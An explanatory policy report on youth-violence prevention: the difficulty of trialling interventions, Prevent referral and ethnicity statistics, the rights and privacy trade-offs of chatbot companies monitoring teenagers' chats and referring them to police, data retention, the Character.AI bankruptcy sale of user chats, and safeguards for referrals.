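Attacks are so rare that a trial would need a very large number of participants to detect a change in how often they happen. Suppose 1 in 1,000 referred teenagers (an invented figure) would go on to commit serious violence, and a programme halved that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 teenagers with the programme and 47,000 without it. The total of 94,000 is about 20 years of child referrals to Prevent at the 2024–25 level. Kolbe could find a difference among 113 people only because so many of them were joining an armed group. Even at that rate, detecting a halving from 16% would normally take about 255 people in each group.

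Trials of these interventions also raise ethical problems. Few officials would agree to withhold help from a boy who seems dangerous for the sake of a study. Trials need consent, usually from parents as well as the young person. Families that refuse probably differ from those that accept, and may include the most worrying ones, so comparing teenagers who accepted help with those who turned it down would be misleading. Some participants drop out, and those who stay may give the answers they think researchers want, especially if they expect the police to see them.

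Several study designs avoid the worst of these problems. The simplest is to give everyone the usual support and draw lots for something extra, such as home visits. This would repeat Kolbe's comparison without the serious flaw in how the groups were formed, and nobody would lose help they would otherwise have had. If there are too few mentors for everyone, drawing lots to decide the order may be fairer than letting an official choose, as long as urgent cases go first.

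Authorities can also introduce a programme area by area in random order and compare the areas that have it with those still waiting. England had an opportunity to do this in April 2025, when nine councils began monthly meetings about people who had left Prevent but still posed a risk. Researchers can also allocate whole schools at random, as in the Virginia threat assessment trial. If random allocation is impossible, they can match participants with similar young people elsewhere, or follow referral figures for years before and after a change. Lewis and colleagues would have accepted studies using any of these designs but found almost none.

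They also recommend following young people for longer and studying which parts of a programme help whom, and in what circumstances. That needs numerical data and detailed interviews, particularly with neurodivergent teenagers and girls, for whom a programme designed around boys may not work.

Trials can be much smaller if they measure something more common than violence. A trial with about 175 teenagers in each group would have a good chance of detecting a modest improvement in attitudes (0.3 standard deviations). About 500 children a year in England and Wales accept Channel support, so such a trial is possible if most of them agree to take part. Attitudes are a poor substitute for behaviour, so it would help to also record whether participants kept attending, returned to school or were referred again.

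A chatbot company could run a trial more easily than a Channel panel could. When its chatbot suggests that a resentful teenager talk to someone, it could randomly either give a standard line about a trusted adult or ask which teacher they get on with. A week later, it could ask both groups whether they had talked to anyone. The company would need the consent of the teenagers and their parents, and an independent team to analyse the results. The trial would have to exclude conversations about planned violence, because every teenager in that position should get the strongest response available.

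## What do monitoring and referral cost in civil liberties?

Researchers who test a chatbot's replies on teenagers need consent from the teenagers and their parents, but a company that scans teenagers' chats for signs of danger, and occasionally passes what it finds to the police, usually relies on terms of service that few of them have read. Critics argue that such monitoring and referral infringe several of the children's rights, while supporters reply that they are needed to protect the rights of other children.

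### Rights on both sides

Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 16 protects under-18s from arbitrary interference with their privacy. Articles 13, 14 and 17 cover expression, freedom of thought and access to information. Article 2 forbids discrimination, including punishing a child for a parent's opinions, which matters if a boy learned his hatred from his father. But Article 6 protects children's lives and Article 19 obliges governments to protect them from violence, so the treaty protects the classmates a boy plans to stab as well as the boy himself.

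The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the treaty it monitors to digital technology in General Comment 25 (2021), which is influential but not binding. The committee accepts interference with a child's privacy if it has a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, uses as little data as possible and is proportionate. It opposes surveillance that is routine, indiscriminate or hidden from the child, and warns that safety monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline. It also wants governments to treat children recruited by violent extremist groups primarily as victims.

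Software that scans every teenager's messages looks like routine, indiscriminate surveillance. A company could reply that few teenagers are meaningfully under surveillance, because nobody reads the messages the software doesn't flag. That argument is reasonable if the software keeps no data on teenagers it doesn't flag, but weaker if it gives every user a lasting risk score.

In the United States, the Constitution restrains governments but not private companies, so OpenAI can read and report chats without a warrant. If a law forced companies to search chats, courts might treat them as agents of the police, who usually need a warrant. Federal law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. The law also protects hateful opinions, and in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a state can punish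 a threat only if the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would see it as threatening.

European law imposes more duties on companies. Under the EU's data protection regulation, and Britain's version of it, a company needs special justification to process data about political opinions or religious beliefs. People can also ask a service to erase data it collected from them as children. But governments also have a duty to protect life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life.

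### Will teenagers stop asking for help?

Teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that a stranger could read the chat and contact their parents. The most relevant figures come from a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that campaigns for digital rights, which asked American high school pupils about monitoring software. About six in ten agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of monitoring, and about eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for.

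Those answers probably overstate the harm, because the pupils were responding to statements that suggested an effect, and a pupil who avoids a subject on a school laptop can look it up on a phone. There is better evidence of changed behaviour among the general public. Jonathon Penney (2016) studied views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence. Views fell by roughly 20–30%, even though reading the articles was lawful.

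Neither study involved chatbots, so the size of the effect is unknown, but a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose 100,000 teenagers urgently need help, and monitoring leads an adult to contact half of those who write to a chatbot about their problem. If monitoring keeps 20% of the teenagers from writing, adults contact 40,000, and 20,000 lose whatever good the chatbot's reply would have done. Monitoring is then worthwhile if contact with an adult does more than half as much good as a reply. If monitoring keeps 60% from writing, adults contact only 20,000 and 60,000 lose the reply, so contact has to do more than three times as much good as a reply.

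Some teenagers may hope that somebody will notice, as some mass shooters who leaked their plans perhaps did. OpenAI could measure the effect of its alerts by tracking how often teenagers bring up suicide or violence before and after linking their account to a parent's, and comparing the change with unlinked accounts.

### Opinions as warning signs

The British law that requires schools and hospitals to look out for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism also covers non-violent extremism. Prevent Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the programme, argues that this leads to surveillance of lawful expression. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, considers it sensible for teachers to notice intolerant ideas that can reasonably be linked to terrorism. But he thinks a counter-terrorism programme is the wrong way to deal with extremism in general, and points out that "extremism"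 is not an element of any criminal offence in Britain.

Newspapers have published many stories of absurd referrals. According to Anderson, some of these stories are true, but one of the best known was highly misleading, so they are a poor guide to how often teachers overreact.

The case of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, shows why some people want teachers to report beliefs. In 2014 his school noticed that he was often absent, refused to deal with female staff and did not want to live among non-believers. None of this was a crime, but the school was right to worry. The case also shows how little officials can learn by asking about someone's beliefs. Ali told the officers who visited him that Islamic State was "a joke", and officials dropped plans for further meetings after he had met a mentor once.

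A chatbot can argue with a user straight away, which a teacher worried about a pupil's views may not feel able to do. If a teenage boy blames refugees for losing his place on a football team, the chatbot can dispute the claim without telling anyone. But if he writes that he is going to hurt the boy who replaced him, somebody may need to intervene. Reporting him for blaming refugees would penalise a lawful opinion and prevent very little violence, since most teenagers with such opinions never attack anyone.

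### Who gets referred

Since November 2025, the Home Office has published the ethnicity of people referred to Prevent. Henrys's *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent* reports the figures for the year to September 2025. They cover only 5,315 of the 10,293 referrals, because the form does not require people to record ethnicity, and 1,100 of the 1,810 cases that Channel adopted. The table compares these figures with the 2021 census and shows what share of each group's recorded referrals became Channel cases.

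| Ethnicity | Share of population | Share of referrals | Share of Channel cases | Referrals that became Channel cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 68% | 76% | 23% |
| Asian | 9% | 18% | 14% | 17% |
| Black | 4% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Other | 5% | 7% | 4% | 13% |

Among referrals with a recorded ethnicity, Asian and black people each make up about twice the share that they do of the population. Missing data cannot easily explain this. Even if none of the referrals without a recorded ethnicity concerned an Asian or black person, the two groups would still make up about 9% and 4% of all referrals, the same as their shares of the population. Age probably explains some of the gap, because just over half of referrals concern under-18s, and the Asian and black populations are younger than the white one.

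The last column is harder to explain by age. If teachers and others referred every group on equally strong evidence, a similar share of each group's referrals should lead to support. The lower rates for Asian and black people suggest that some referrers act on weaker evidence about them. Other possible explanations are that panels underrate some cases, or that white people's referrals more often involve a right-wing ideology and panels often take on such cases.

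Only 8% of referrals now concern Islamist extremism, compared with 20% for the extreme right. Critics often cite older claims that half of the children referred were Muslim or Asian, but the current share for all ages is far lower. Anderson found the claim that professionals target Muslims hard to reconcile with the referral statistics, but he wrote before the Home Office published its ethnicity data. Asian people are still over-represented, which a fall in Islamist cases does not explain.

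Rights & Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate* reports that 1,833 referrals, or 18%, involved diagnosed or suspected autism, up from 14% in the previous release. Estimates of autism in the general population usually range from 1% to 3%. According to SACPA's *Extreme rightwing referrals to Prevent rise 42% amid record anti-terror reporting* (2026), 36% of people referred had at least one recorded mental health condition or form of neurodiversity.

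Rights & Security International, a human rights group, found no persuasive evidence that autism is linked to violence. Teachers may mistake an autistic pupil's intense interest in weapons or blunt remark for a threat. They may also know more about autistic pupils because they already keep records on them. Professionals can also dismiss a real threat by putting it down to autism, as they did with the Southport attacker's behaviour.

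A chatbot company usually doesn't know a user's ethnicity, which removes one source of bias but not others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting hate speech was more likely to label posts in African American English as offensive than other posts. A company could check for similar errors by testing its detector on pairs of invented chats that differ only in dialect, religious phrases or the directness typical of some autistic writers. If the detector flagged one version more often, the company would know about the problem before it reported a real child.

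### Six years on file

A Prevent referral creates a police record for a child, though not a criminal record. Anderson explains that counter-terrorism police keep the data for six years after closing a referral, and that Channel data stay on file for six years after a review, which is held 12 months after support ends. The police may keep Channel data longer for policing reasons. Past participation does not appear in employers' checks and normally should not affect a person's education or career. But MI5, the security service, can obtain the information where the law allows and national security requires it.

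In the year to September 2025, 393 referrals concerned children aged 10 or under. If the police closed an eight-year-old's case that year, they would keep his record until he was 14. About 3,700 referrals of children closed without reaching a panel in 2024–25. At that rate, after six years the police would hold records of about 22,000 such referrals, some of them about the same children.

Courts have sometimes found that the police keep records too long. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had broken data protection law and breached a boy's right to privacy by continuing to hold records of a Prevent referral made when he was 11.

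An earlier official review suggested that people would be more willing to refer others if referral records were kept for less time. Officials reconsidered the rules and decided that the risks of shorter retention outweighed the benefits. The Southport case partly supports their decision, because officers needed to see the attacker's 2019 referral when they considered the two from 2021. The police could reduce the harm of keeping records by sealing them when a case closes and opening them only if somebody refers the person again.

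### The dispute over Prevent

Many human rights groups want to end Prevent. Alba Kapoor of Amnesty International called it "ineffective" and "discriminatory" in *Prevent's own data proves scheme cannot tackle rising extremism, campaigners warn*. In 2023 the UN's children's rights committee suggested that referrals discriminate against and stigmatise children from minorities, and in 2024 the UN's committee on racial discrimination called for an end to the legal duty to refer. Sir Declan Morgan, who chaired an independent commission on British counter-terrorism policy, called the present approach "not fit for purpose" in GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. He wants local councils to handle these cases as part of their wider work against violence.

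Anderson replies that hostile campaigners, academics and UN bodies often cite one another and do not always seem to aim for balance. The public servants he met struck him as fair-minded, though he acknowledges seeing only a limited part of the programme. He also cites a 2020 survey in which 56% of British Muslims had not heard of Prevent. After a neutral explanation, 80% supported it, many with reservations, compared with 85% of the wider public. The survey is good evidence against the claim that British Muslims overwhelmingly reject the programme, but it does not show how Prevent treats the children it deals with.

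Supporters and critics of Prevent both overstate the evidence. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the programme had "moved" more than 6,000 people away from violent ideologies. The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) says only that the programme has supported over 6,000 people since 2015. Nobody knows how many of them would have changed anyway. The title of Prevent Watch's *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026) misrepresents the auditors' findings. The National Audit Office found evidence that support benefits the people who receive it, but concluded that it is inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism.

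The dispute matters to a chatbot company mainly because a referral would send a teenager into this system. The evidence of unequal treatment and long data retention is solid enough to take seriously, whatever one thinks of the programme's aims. It supports making fewer, better-founded referrals but does not show that a company should never make one.

### Chats for sale

A company that keeps chats to protect children may later lose control of them. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered its app for sale along with its users' accounts and conversations. On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in court. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American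 accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged.

Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening bidder in Character.AI's auction of user chats, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character.AI chose it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, a judge accepted the bid on condition that Character.AI name the investor behind it, which was the New York firm Octave Advisors. Rijo (2026) explained in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent, and that its privacy promises lapsed on completion of the sale.

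The states pointed out that Character.AI had told users it did not sell personal information for money, and that federal law bars companies from sharing data about under-13s without a parent's permission. A Texas law requires a parent's permission to sell any minor's identifying information, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies and most of the states had asked for an independent privacy expert to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

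On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. It said the sale would not include under-18s' accounts or associated data, and denied that it was selling to a data buyer, since the new owner would continue to run the app. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

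If the court approves those terms, they will meet part of the states' objection. But they depend on the company knowing who is under 18. If, hypothetically, 5% of the roughly 19 million accounts not registered to minors belonged to children, the buyer would receive about 950,000 children's accounts. The states also wanted to exclude chats that users wrote as minors. The announcement refers only to accounts of users under 18, so it may not cover chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16.

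Risk scores meant to protect users can also endanger them, because anyone who later obtains the scores has a list of people the company considered troubled, linked to their private chats. A company may also be unable to keep a promise to delete chats. In 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months. It is safer not to store sensitive labels for long.

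### The case for reading and reporting

Supporters of monitoring point to the people killed in Southport and Tumbler Ridge, who also had a right to protection and whose attackers had raised alarm beforehand. They argue that absolute privacy for teenagers puts other people at risk without their consent.

Monitoring may also help the teenager being monitored. Online groups blackmail children into hurting themselves, and the professionals the Children's Commissioner interviewed were deeply worried about children being drawn into violence online. An adult who intervenes early may save a teenager from years in prison and protect his potential victims.

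Companies already read flagged chats, so reporting a danger is not the first intrusion on a user's privacy. Once a reviewer has read that a boy wants to kill his classmates, staying silent does little to protect the boy's privacy and may lead to his classmates' deaths.

Civil liberties groups could accept most of this and still object to many referrals. A reviewer who reads a chat and takes no further action affects a teenager much less than a police visit or a six-year record does. The right to protection also supports only measures that protect somebody, and false alarms vastly outnumber real plans unless the triggers are narrow. These arguments matter most in doubtful cases. If a boy has named his target, obtained a weapon and chosen a day, privacy is a poor reason not to report him, and a report would pass the UN committee's proportionality test.

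### Safeguards and who has adopted them

Most proposals to limit the harm involve one of six safeguards. Companies and governments have adopted each of them only in part.

| Safeguard | What it means | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | Refer people for signs of a plan, not for opinions | OpenAI reports imminent and credible risks to the police, under criteria it has loosened. Prevent also accepts concerns about beliefs |
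| Human review | A trained person reads the chat before anyone outside hears of it | OpenAI does this for alerts to parents and the police. Specialist officers assess Prevent referrals |
| Notice | Children know beforehand what a company may pass on, and learn afterwards if it did | OpenAI describes its procedure publicly. Channel needs a parent's consent to support a child, but anyone can make a referral without it |
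| Appeal | A child or parent can challenge a mistake | ChatGPT users can contest an age estimate. Prevent has a complaints unit |
| Deletion | Records expire after a fixed time | New York requires companies to delete age-check data. Prevent referral records normally last six years after closure |
| Published numbers | The public can see how many people are referred, and with what result | The Home Office publishes yearly figures. Canada's bill would require them from chatbot companies |

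Prevent's complaints unit has moved to the office of the Independent Prevent Commissioner, and the Home Office has promised to report by the end of 2026 on whether the unit needs legal powers. Without them, it may be unable to make a reluctant police force change a record. No comparable body exists for a teenager whom a chatbot company has reported to the police by mistake. He could complain to the company, but the police would already have his name.

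Notice is the safeguard that conflicts most clearly with safety, because telling a boy that the police are on their way could give him time to attack or run. A general warning at sign-up avoids this problem, but a company should tell a user that they have been referred only once the police or a child protection worker agrees that it is safe. An unlimited delay would make the promise of notice worthless, so somebody independent should have to approve any delay beyond a few months.

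Human review slows the process and depends on the reviewers' judgement. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in October 2026 in which researchers asked ChatGPT risky questions from four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. All four were linked to a parent's account, but only two parents' accounts received a warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software missed the other two conversations or a reviewer decided against an alert, so tightening the review could make matters worse.

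If a company deletes every dismissed case within a month, outsiders cannot check whether its reviewers dismissed the wrong ones or flagged one group too often. The company could let an independent auditor examine a random sample before deletion, and then keep only the totals. Those totals need some detail, because the Home Office's overall number of Prevent referrals did not show whether groups were treated unequally. Even now, ethnicity is missing for nearly half of the referrals, which makes the pattern harder to interpret.
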